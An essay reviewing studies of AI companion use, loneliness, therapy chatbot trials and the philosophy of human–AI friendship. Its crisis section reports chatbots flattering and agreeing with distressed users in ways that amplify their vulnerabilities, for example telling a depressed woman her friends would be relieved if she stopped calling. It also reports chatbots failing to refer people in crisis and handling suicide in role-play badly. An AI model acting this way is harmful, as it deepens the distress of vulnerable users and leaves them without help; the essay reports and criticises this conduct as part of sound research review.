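Experiments lasting three or four weeks can't show what happens to someone who talks to Replika every night for a year, so researchers mostly have to study people who chose to use an AI companion. They face the same problem as Gallup, whose survey couldn't show whether loneliness leads young people to AI companions, AI companions make them lonelier, or something else causes both. For example, a man who moves to a city where he knows nobody will probably feel lonelier and chat more, but he would have been lonely without the chatbot too. All three explanations can also be true of the same person.

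Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show whether the chatting or the loneliness came first. Suppose people who chat a lot in January are lonelier in May than their January loneliness would predict. Their loneliness in May can't have caused their chatting in January. But researchers can still be misled if something else causes both the chatting and, later, the loneliness. A woman sliding into depression might start confiding in ChatGPT in January, while she still feels close to her friends, and feel cut off from them by May. In the surveys, it would look as though the chatbot had made her lonely.

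### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over a year. The surveys were four months apart, and 979 people completed all four. Participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included life advice and regular conversation as well as companionship. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

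The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of how socially connected they were.

| Measure | Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use later? | Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

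The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, because only the first result appeared on both measures. The second result depends on one question, and a bad week or an odd reading of that question can easily sway a single answer. Folk and Dunn also call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Researchers who explore many relationships in their data will find some by chance.

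In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn offers another explanation for the difference. In her view, feelings of emotional isolation come and go, while a person's sense of social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect chatbot use to change. If she is right, both results could be accurate, and people who use chatbots more would feel somewhat more isolated without coming to see themselves as friendless. That would still be a harm, but a milder one than losing their friends. However, a measure of social connection that hardly changes would also show no change if chatbots did no harm.

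Folk and Dunn checked whether major life events, such as a move, a breakup or a new baby, could explain the pattern. None of these predicted more chatbot use four months later, not even a breakup, which tended to leave people feeling less connected. This makes the story of the man in the new city less likely as a general explanation, though it doesn't rule out slower changes such as depression.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* used Reddit posts, rather than surveys or interviews, to try to separate cause from effect. It identified 3,451 users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. It then matched them with other users who had posted about as often, used similar words and expressed similar levels of distress beforehand. Some of the comparison users had posted about general-purpose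 chatbots, some about voice assistants such as Alexa, and some about neither.

The researchers compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If the share of lonely-sounding posts rose by five percentage points among Replika users and by two among the matched users, they would attribute the extra three to Replika. They found that language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more among Replika users. So did expressions of grief and words showing an interpersonal focus, which earlier research has linked to better psychological outcomes.

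Matching accounts for many pre-existing differences, but not for events just before a person joined the forum. A woman may install Replika because her husband has died, and her posts will be sadder that year with or without Replika. The software also measured language, not feelings. Someone who joins a forum where people discuss loneliness may write about it more without becoming lonelier, and may even be explaining that Replika helped.

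### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

How people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. They measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging. They also analysed chat histories that 237 participants donated.

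About 12% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using Character.AI. They scored about half a point lower on a seven-point well-being scale than people who used it as intensively for other reasons. Well-being was also lower among people whose chat histories contained a larger share of companionship conversations.

Heavier use in general went with higher well-being, perhaps partly because of how the researchers measured use. Their intensity scale covered time spent chatting, but also whether people were proud to tell others about their use, which people who are doing well may find easier to say. In the smaller group who donated their chats, heavier use had no clear link with well-being.

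Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those most willing to disclose personal things to chatbots had the lowest well-being. For everyone else, disclosure went with slightly higher well-being. This contrast is fairly fragile, because it appeared when the researchers classified people by the main purpose they gave for using chatbots, but not by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

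People who disclose more to chatbots may have lower well-being partly because they were already unhappy. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. Someone with suicidal thoughts probably had low well-being before opening the app, and has more painful things to disclose than someone who is content. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappiness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots.

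### Is it worse for people with few human contacts?

Press accounts of this research were more alarming. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a news article from the university where most of the researchers work, reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks, especially if they wanted companionship. The university's news site republished the article as *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), with a summary saying that people with few offline contacts "felt more lonely after" seeking emotional support. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell whether anyone felt lonelier afterward.

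The paper doesn't support the claim about small networks either. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, and their well-being was lower in general. But Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the gap in well-being between companionship users and other users depended on network size. A further test suggested that any difference in the gap was too small to matter. The estimate is imprecise, though, because only about 130 people named companionship as their main purpose.

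The paper's results for intensity of use are the opposite of what the press account suggests. Among people with average-sized networks, each step up in intensity was associated with well-being about 0.25 points higher. The figure works out to about 0.36 points for people with small networks (one standard deviation below average) and about 0.14 for people with large ones, so the association was strongest among people with few human contacts. The researchers describe the same result as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. Both descriptions fit the data, but the data don't establish a cause.

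*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who used AI for companionship were less lonely than the others, by about 1.2 points on a scale that usually runs from 3 to 9. The gap was larger among people with relatively few human ties (1.6 points) than among those with many (0.7 points). These figures account for differences in health, household and access to technology.

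Defenders of the loneliness argument would predict this, since the people with the least company seem to gain the most. But reverse causation can also make AI companions look good, because learning to use a chatbot at 75 takes some energy and curiosity, and a person who has given up on company may not bother. The Guangzhou researchers surveyed people only once and did not choose them at random. They also found that among companionship users, those more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. Perhaps dependence does harm, or perhaps the loneliest people come to depend on the AI most.

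The Chinese and American results don't necessarily conflict. The Guangzhou survey compared people who used AI for companionship with people who didn't, while the American survey compared different kinds of Character.AI users, most of them under 36. Neither focused on severely lonely people, and the Association for Psychological Science reports that it is still unknown whether chatbots help them. Dunn suggests thinking of chatbots as potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else.

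### What had changed a year later

The Stanford team also surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). By then, 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots. People who had used them most intensively at the start were the most likely to continue. Those who had mainly wanted companionship were no more likely to continue than anyone else, which is some evidence against the idea that companionship is especially hard to give up.

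Among the 331 people who continued, 173 described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did a year later. Romance was rare in both surveys, at under 4%.

People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to use them heavily a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being than their starting well-being would predict. The estimated indirect effect, which combines these two links, was between -0.02 and -0.03. If one person's engagement at the start was one standard deviation higher than another's, continued use would account for a difference in later well-being of only about two or three hundredths of a standard deviation, which is far too small to notice in any one person's life. Heavy use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later.

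Even this small estimate depends on comparing chatbot use and well-being in the same survey, so reverse causation is again a problem. Someone who has had a terrible year may be unhappy and chatting more because of it. The researchers tried to address this by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the two surveys. The link with lower well-being remained, but it weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use. If chatbots gradually lowered well-being, you would expect a clear link with earlier use. A link that is strongest for current use is also consistent with unhappiness leading people to chat.

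Another weakness is that 63% of the participants didn't return, mainly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. But the people who came back had been less happy at the start, and had used chatbots less intensively, than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for differences they had measured, but couldn't correct for others, such as whether the heaviest users disappeared because they were doing very well or very badly.

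### Does chatting replace time with people?

A companion that cheers someone up for an hour might leave them lonelier after a year if it displaces time with other people. In the follow-up survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being.

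Their own figures suggest that time with people plays a smaller role. The indirect effect through time with people was about -0.02, while the unexplained part of the link was -0.05 or -0.06, so time with people accounts for only about 30% of the total. The unexplained part wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't mean it was zero. The researchers also asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether someone who spent little time with friends had withdrawn from them or had always been alone that much.

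*Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* (Xiao, 2026) surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had recently used a companion app. They rated statements about whether AI had displaced other people in their lives, such as whether they now chatted with AI during some of the time they used to spend with friends or family. Heavier users were lonelier, and this perceived displacement accounted for about a third of the link.

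Users may be poor judges of whether the app has displaced people in their lives, though. A lonely person might blame it for a social life that had already faded. Companion use had a correlation of 0.44 with believing that it had displaced people (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but only -0.11 with how often people said they saw friends or family. Heavier users therefore reported seeing people slightly less often, but the difference was much weaker than their accounts of displacement would suggest.

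Chatting with an AI companion can also replace activities like watching television rather than time with people. And people were already talking to each other less before ChatGPT existed. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. A person who talks less than they did in 2010 may therefore do so for reasons other than chatbots, though this doesn't show that chatbots are harmless.

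Talking to a chatbot sometimes leads people to talk to each other. In another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the rest talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

The best evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from an experiment in which people gave them up. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They used software to block participants' access to more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The researchers assigned the length at random, so loneliness can't have determined who went without AI for longer.

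People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, although their mood and general well-being didn't clearly improve. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of those who stopped described turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a colleague a question.

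Most of these participants were not companion users. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of them, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. AI probably displaced many small exchanges, such as asking a brother-in-law how to fix a tap. The experiment also required people to accept $40 a week to give up AI, which would put off anyone deeply attached to it. Because participants knew what they were giving up, some may have made a special effort to see friends.

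Stopping benefited people more if they had had a ChatGPT account for longer, regardless of their daily use. If displacement depended only on hours, the people who used AI most each day should have benefited most, and they didn't. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years, so that giving it up changes more. That might apply to people with AI companions too, but stopping could affect them quite differently. Someone who gives up a nightly conversation with Replika might call her sister instead, or she might spend the evening with nobody to talk to.

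## Can chatbots make up for scarce mental health care?

Many people who confide in chatbots want help with depression, panic or grief rather than company. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) quote one person who used AI for mental health support because they "have no money to pay for professional help".

Many people who need mental health care can't get it. According to the access argument, it is reasonable for them to rely on a chatbot, because it is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, feels private, and helps or is at least better than nothing.

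The argument from access to care requires more of chatbots than the argument from loneliness does. An hour's relief from loneliness is worthwhile in itself, but someone with severe depression can feel soothed by a chatbot every evening and get no better. To make up for missing treatment, a chatbot has to reduce symptoms without keeping people away from more effective care.

### How many people go without care?

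*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) collects international estimates of the shortage. Even in high-income countries, fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment. Only 23% of people with depression in those countries receive treatment that meets minimum standards, compared with 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Waiting times for mental health services average more than three months.

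One of the researchers behind Therabot, an American therapy chatbot, told Theravive that there are about 1,600 patients with anxiety or depression for every mental health provider. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week for 46 weeks of the year and gives each patient 12 sessions can treat about 96 people a year, or 6% of the 1,600. Twice as many therapists could still treat only 12%.

But Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that 58% of people with clinical-level problems don't seek professional help. Some don't think they need it, some want to handle things themselves, and some feel too busy. More therapists would do little for people who don't believe they are ill, so the access argument doesn't really cover their use of ChatGPT. Not wanting care can be hard to distinguish from lacking access to it, though, because someone who says she would rather manage alone may have been put off by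 what therapists charge.

### Do people use chatbots because they can't get care?

The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. Sixteen per cent had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, and nine per cent had used it to talk through personal concerns, as they might with a companion.

KFF also asked people who had used AI for physical or mental health advice why they had done so. The most common major reason was wanting a quick answer (65%), and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. About one in five cited difficulty getting or affording care, but this was much more common among young and poorer users.

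| Major reason for using AI for health | All users | Under 30 | 50 and over | Income under $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% | 29% | 12% | 32% |
| No regular provider, or could not get an appointment | 18% | 38% | 6% | about 25% |

These figures combine people who asked about physical health with people who asked about mental health. Access may matter more for mental health. Thirty per cent of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, but the two groups were equally likely to have used it for physical health. Uninsured people tend to be younger, which probably explains some of the gap. But age probably doesn't explain all of it, because young adults also use AI more for physical health, where there was no gap between insured and uninsured people.

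*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults in Pew's June survey used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Twenty-two per cent of all adults (about 65% of those who used chatbots for health) used them to get health information at little or no cost, and 18% (about 53% of those who used chatbots for health) used them to get information they were uncomfortable talking about.

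Cost therefore looks more than three times as important in Pew's survey as in KFF's. The wording probably explains most of the difference, since anyone who likes free things could choose Pew's answer, while KFF's applied only to people who couldn't afford a provider. A West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults distinguished between not wanting to pay and being unable to. According to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 27% of those who had recently used AI for health did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% could not.

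Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. This is also the opposite of what you would expect if lack of care were the main reason for using them. But better-off people use chatbots more in general, so the gap doesn't show that cost is unimportant to the poorer people who do use them.

Many people who turn to AI for emotional support have also had professional help. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of 354 such people, 61% had received mental health care at some point, but only 19% were receiving it at the time. Some of those no longer in care may have been unable to get more, while others may have recovered or not liked it.

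The surveys therefore support the access argument for a substantial minority of users. Most users care more about speed and privacy, which would still attract people to chatbots if therapy were free and plentiful.

### What trials of therapy chatbots have found

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, the first generative AI therapy chatbot to go through a clinical trial. In an eight-week study, they randomly assigned 210 adults to either use Therabot on a smartphone or join a waiting list. The participants had screened positive for major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

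Symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more among people using Therabot than among those on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants felt they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional.

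A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on one know they are missing out and may put off doing anything else about their problem while they wait for help. The trial supports the claim that Therabot is better than nothing, but it doesn't show how Therabot compares with a therapist, or with spending an hour a week with a friend.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues used a tougher comparison, face-to-face group therapy, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026). In a 2025 trial, they randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a conversational AI platform called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, students using Kai had improved more on anxiety than those in group therapy, by about 2.2 points on a 21-point scale. On depression, they had improved by 2 points more than those on the waiting list, on a 27-point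 scale, but no more than those in group therapy. Kai made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

The group therapy that Kai outperformed does not seem to have helped with anxiety. Kai's advantage over the waiting list was also about 2.2 points, so the students in group therapy ended up no less anxious than those who were still waiting. Kai may therefore still be much worse than a good treatment.

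Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that Kai's advantages remained three months later, but about 35% of each group had dropped out by then. Students also rated their own symptoms and knew which treatment they had received. The investigators think such a chatbot is probably best used alongside other care or as an early step.

Several reviews from 2026 pool many trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one that covers 20 trials of generative AI. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students, and *Therapeutic Interaction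 Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers only depression. The table gives their results in standard deviations. A negative number means people with a chatbot had fewer symptoms than the comparison group. Brackets show the 95% confidence interval.

| Trials reviewed | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI (20 trials) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
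| CBT chatbots (10 trials for depression, 8 for anxiety) | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| University students, against little or no treatment (3 and 4 comparisons) | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |
| Chatbots for depression (11 trials) | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | not reviewed |

All four estimates for depression favour chatbots, though the last interval includes zero, as does the first under a stricter calculation. The reviews disagree about anxiety. Chatbots seem likely to have a small or moderate benefit for depression, at least for a few weeks and compared with little or no treatment. Public opinion is less encouraging. Kikuchi and colleagues found that twice as many Americans think chatbots hurt people with depression as think they help.

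However, the trials behind these averages are often poor. In the review of generative AI, 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few followed people for more than three months, and most reported little about safety. Yesil's headline is fair as long as "fails to prove" isn't taken as proof that chatbots don't work.

### Do the results apply to ChatGPT and Replika?

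Therabot's success doesn't show that Replika can treat depression. Therabot's developers combined conversation with evidence-based techniques, and they wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai had a human support team on duty around the clock, which it alerted when it detected signs of acute distress. But someone who tells Replika they can't go on shouldn't count on a person being alerted.

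Companion apps have some of what makes therapy work, such as a listener who seems warm and attentive, but chatbots are worse than therapists at choosing techniques to suit the patient. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research that scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot showed a lot of empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. A depressed man who has stopped going out may need someone to notice this and agree a small first step with him, such as walking to the shop on Tuesday. If his companion only sympathises, he may become more comfortable staying in.

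Not all the evidence favours specialised products. Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot in a pilot trial of 147 adults, none of whom was receiving psychiatric treatment. After three weeks, scores on one depression questionnaire had fallen further in both chatbot groups than in the group without one, by a little under half a standard deviation. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

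ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT, but with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the trial could easily have missed a difference. The trial also provides little evidence about ordinary companion use, such as talking to ChatGPT every night for a year as a boyfriend, because the researchers asked the ChatGPT group to hold nine conversations and treat it as an AI therapist.

A longer trial found no benefit from a chatbot that offered health information. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that researchers randomly assigned 400 expectant and new mothers from ethnic minorities to receive either a maternal health chatbot or monthly children's books. A year later, the two groups had almost identical scores for anxiety and depression. The margins of error allow for a benefit of at most about one point on either scale. The chatbot appears to be Rosie,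 which *A chatbot providing health information for mothers* describes as an educational tool. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that access to any helpful chatbot will improve people's mental health, but not against therapy chatbots.

### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that newer general-purpose chatbots responded much better than older ones to an obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly when suicide came up in creative writing or role-play. It simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026.

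That weakness is especially worrying in companion apps like Character.AI, where much of what people do is role-play. A teenager may express despair through a character without ever saying that they feel it themselves. Companion apps can also use different models from ChatGPT's, with instructions to stay in character, so an improvement in ChatGPT doesn't guarantee that these apps improve too.

Recognising distress is also different from getting someone help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, describes what appears to be the same research, by the company Scale AI. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but gave no referral in 35% of test conversations,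 and long exchanges were the worst. (The headline is wrong, since the figure is a share of conversations, not of chatbots.)

A chatbot that doesn't refer someone to a helpline isn't always making a dangerous mistake. Some people already know the number and want to talk first, and friends don't always suggest one either. But a chatbot can't drive over as a friend can, so referring people to someone who can act is one of the most useful things it can do.

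Chatbots can also make a bad state of mind worse. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reports on an evaluation of 810 conversations in which chatbots often amplified people's psychological vulnerabilities. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might agree with a depressed woman that her friends would be relieved if she stopped calling.

These tests show what chatbots can get wrong, but not how often real users come to harm. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review that found 22 types of possible harm in 119 publications. The review concluded that nobody knows how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how much they affect users.

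### Better than what?

Whether a chatbot is better than nothing matters most when no other help is available. A man with mild anxiety who has to wait four months for his first appointment may lose little by talking to ChatGPT in the meantime. But a woman whose depression is getting worse could lose a great deal if the chatbot makes her less likely to ask for help from a sister who would come round. Others could talk to a person by calling a helpline.

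*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death. She had a therapist but didn't tell the therapist, her parents or her best friend, so lack of access to care can't explain her silence. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them, or she might have told no one.

Such cases raise the question of whether chatbots generally delay care or lead people to it. In KFF's poll, 42% of those who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional. They may have done so anyway, and some of the other 58% may not have needed to. Without a comparison group of similar people who didn't use AI, we can't tell what difference the chatbot made.

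KFF also stresses that young adults were more likely than older ones to have used AI for mental health without following up with a professional. This seems to be because more young adults use it. Of adults under 30, 28% had used AI for mental health and 16% had done so without following up, so about 57% of the young users didn't follow up, almost the same as the 58% for users of all ages.

The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites polls as a sign that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care, since about eight in ten adults still consult a professional for health information. That figure is reassuring about medicine in general, but it doesn't show whether people seek professional help for their mental health, because it would include someone who saw a doctor about a bad knee and told only ChatGPT about wanting to die.

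Chatbots have helped some people to reach care. Seven per cent of the adults KFF polled had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care. One suicidal participant quoted in Hobbs and colleagues' study said that AI suggested many ways to seek help, and others felt better prepared to discuss treatment with a professional. But a chatbot could also give someone just enough relief that they cancel an appointment with a professional.

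A trial could measure whether a chatbot helps people while they wait for therapy and whether it affects whether they start it. Researchers could randomly give a chatbot to half the people on a waiting list, count how many in each half turn up for their first session, and check how everyone is doing six months later. If the chatbot group turned up as often and felt better while waiting, the access argument would be much stronger.

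### When the available care doesn't suit the person

Even people who live near a clinic and can afford care may not be able to get suitable help. In a November 2026 study, Hobbs and colleagues surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for mental health, sexual health and relationships. A lesbian in a rural, religious area said she would be much more comfortable asking "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than a person who might be prejudiced. Another participant had asked AI about their sexuality before coming out, and several said they had no one else to turn to.

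Participants also repeatedly mentioned cost. One used AI because it was free and said they would "rather an actual therapist in all cases". For people like this, a chatbot is a fallback, so the popularity of chatbots doesn't show that people prefer them to human care.

LGBTQ+ participants were nevertheless less likely than the others to have used chatbots, by 8.5 percentage points averaged over 15 situations. The comparison group had only 13 people, so this estimate is rough, with an interval from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely. Only a third of transgender participants felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. So it would be a mistake to defend AI companions on the grounds that LGBTQ+ people in general want them.

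Chatbots may also be less private than the access argument suggests. A user can confide in one without people at church finding out, but the company may keep a record of the conversation. One transgender man avoided mentioning that he was transgender because he feared the government might be tracking transgender people. The people who most need a confidant outside their community may also be harmed most if their conversations leak.

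For disabled and housebound people, travel can be as much of a barrier as cost. They can use a chatbot without needing a lift, a carer to drive them or the energy for a journey, and they can stop after five minutes if they have to. Video calls with a therapist also remove the need to travel, but they usually have to be booked in advance, which is difficult for people whose illness makes it impossible to predict when they will be well enough to talk.

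Some autistic people find it easier to write than to speak, or want time to think before they reply. Typing to a chatbot allows both. Past mistreatment can be another reason to prefer a chatbot, as the bullied autistic commenter under the *60 Minutes* video showed. But a chatbot that accepts a person's account of every quarrel without question could be a bad guide for someone who already finds other people hard to understand.

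These reasons are plausible, but they are not evidence that chatbots help. None of the trials described above set out to recruit housebound or autistic people, and the Kuta trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The people for whom the access argument is strongest could respond to a chatbot quite differently from a distressed but otherwise healthy student.

### Would chatbots entrench second-class care?

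Even if chatbots help individuals, they could make the shortage of care worse. A government or insurer that can offer everyone a cheap chatbot may feel less pressure to pay for therapists. People with money would then keep seeing human therapists while everyone else used chatbots. Hobbs and colleagues call chatbots vital but imperfect resources for LGBTQ+ people and ask policymakers to address the shortages that lead people to use them.

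Better-off Americans use chatbots more for health, so chatbots aren't yet mainly a service for the poor. But income may affect whether people use them to supplement care, such as therapy, or to replace it. In the West Health and Gallup survey, more than half of the people who used AI for health did so to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. In KFF's poll, nearly a third of users with low incomes turned to AI largely because they couldn't afford a provider.

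The usual reply is that people in need can't wait for the system to improve. A clinic that opens in three years can't treat someone who is having panic attacks now, and refusing to use ChatGPT won't help fund that clinic. The scale of the shortage strengthens this reply. If doubling the number of therapists would still leave most people with anxiety or depression untreated, anyone who wants to keep chatbots out of mental health care needs to explain what those people should do instead.

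This reply defends the person having panic attacks well, but it defends the health minister much less well because he, unlike her, has power over how many therapists there are. It can be reasonable for her to rely on a chatbot and still wrong for him to offer her nothing else.

The prediction that chatbots will reduce funding could turn out to be false. Chatbots might increase demand for therapists by helping people recognise that they need one. Much depends on whether health services count people who are given a chatbot as treated. Yesil notes that some are already looking to chatbots to shorten therapy waiting lists. A service that gave people a chatbot and let them keep their place in the queue would be adding to their care. If it counted them as treated, the waiting list would get shorter even though none of them had seen a therapist.

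## Is attachment to something that cannot care back bad for a person?

Measuring someone's loneliness and symptoms can't settle whether their attachment to a chatbot is bad for them. Some philosophers think it would be bad in one respect even if the person felt better every day and lost no friends over it. Others think it can be a real good, whether or not it counts as friendship.

Two invented people help test these arguments. Arthur is an 84-year-old widower who can't leave his flat. Nobody visits him, and every evening he talks to a Replika companion called Rose. Maya is a 20-year-old student who used to see her friends several times a week. Since the autumn she has spent most evenings with a boyfriend she made on Character.AI, and she now turns down invitations.

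### Does friendship require mutual care?

Many critics begin with what friendship requires. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, argues that friends must care about each other for the other's own sake, and that this care must dispose them to look after each other. Helton uses "friendship" broadly enough to cover some romances.

On this account, Rose fails because software with no consciousness or emotions doesn't care whether Arthur is comforted, even if it comforts him. Arthur fails too, because however much he may long to be good to Rose, nothing can go well or badly for Rose in its own right. A car runs well or badly only relative to what it is for and what its owner wants, and Helton thinks the same is true of a chatbot. *With friends like these*, a paper in the journal *Topoi*, rests its whole case on this point, arguing that you can't be friends with an AI because you can't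 sensibly be a friend to one.

You might object that Arthur's readiness to care doesn't depend on what Rose is. A woman who writes loving letters to her brother, not knowing that he has died, is no less caring. Helton replies to this kind of objection that friendship is so valuable partly because it is reciprocal, which requires a friend who can be helped. That is a fair point about friendship, but it doesn't mean there is anything wrong with Arthur.

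The philosopher John Danaher defends friendship with machines. In an essay for IEET, he sets out the critics' case, which comes from Aristotle's ideal of friendship between good people. Such friendship requires mutuality, authenticity, equality and diversity, which critics say robots can't provide. Danaher rejects this conclusion in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). According to the University of Oxford's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, he argues that we can't see into our human friends' minds either and judge them by how they consistently behave, so it would be arbitrary to demand more of a robot.

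In *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, Klingsheim (2025) replies that Danaher confuses the evidence for friendship with friendship itself. Suppose Ala does everything a friend would do for Pia, but only because she is popular and he wants the status. Ala isn't a good friend, even if Pia never finds out. Friendly behaviour is good evidence of friendship in people because people are capable of friendly feelings, and those who fake them usually give themselves away. Chatbots behave in a friendly way without having those feelings.

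Klingsheim's reply seems right if chatbots don't care. VandenHombergh (2026), in *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship*, points out that we can't be certain of this even now, and that it may not stay true. But a chatbot that did care would raise a different problem, because its makers would have rigged it to want our friendship. VandenHombergh compares befriending it to marrying a Juliet whose family has groomed her since infancy to love only Romeo. Befriending such a chatbot would wrong it, but wouldn't necessarily be bad for Arthur.

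Other defenders use a looser definition of friendship. Munn and Weijers, in *Can we be friends with AI?*, require only mostly rewarding interactions and mutual positive intentions. Arthur's evenings are rewarding, but the second condition raises the earlier dispute again, since it is unclear whether a program built to be helpful intends anything. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) notes that Epicureans valued friends for reducing fear and bringing tranquillity, and may not have strictly required reciprocity, and that Confucian ethics values unequal relationships, such as those between parents and children. The Confucian comparison helps Rose less, because parents and children can both care. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, concludes that these relationships are "quasi-friendships", which appear to be friendships but aren't.

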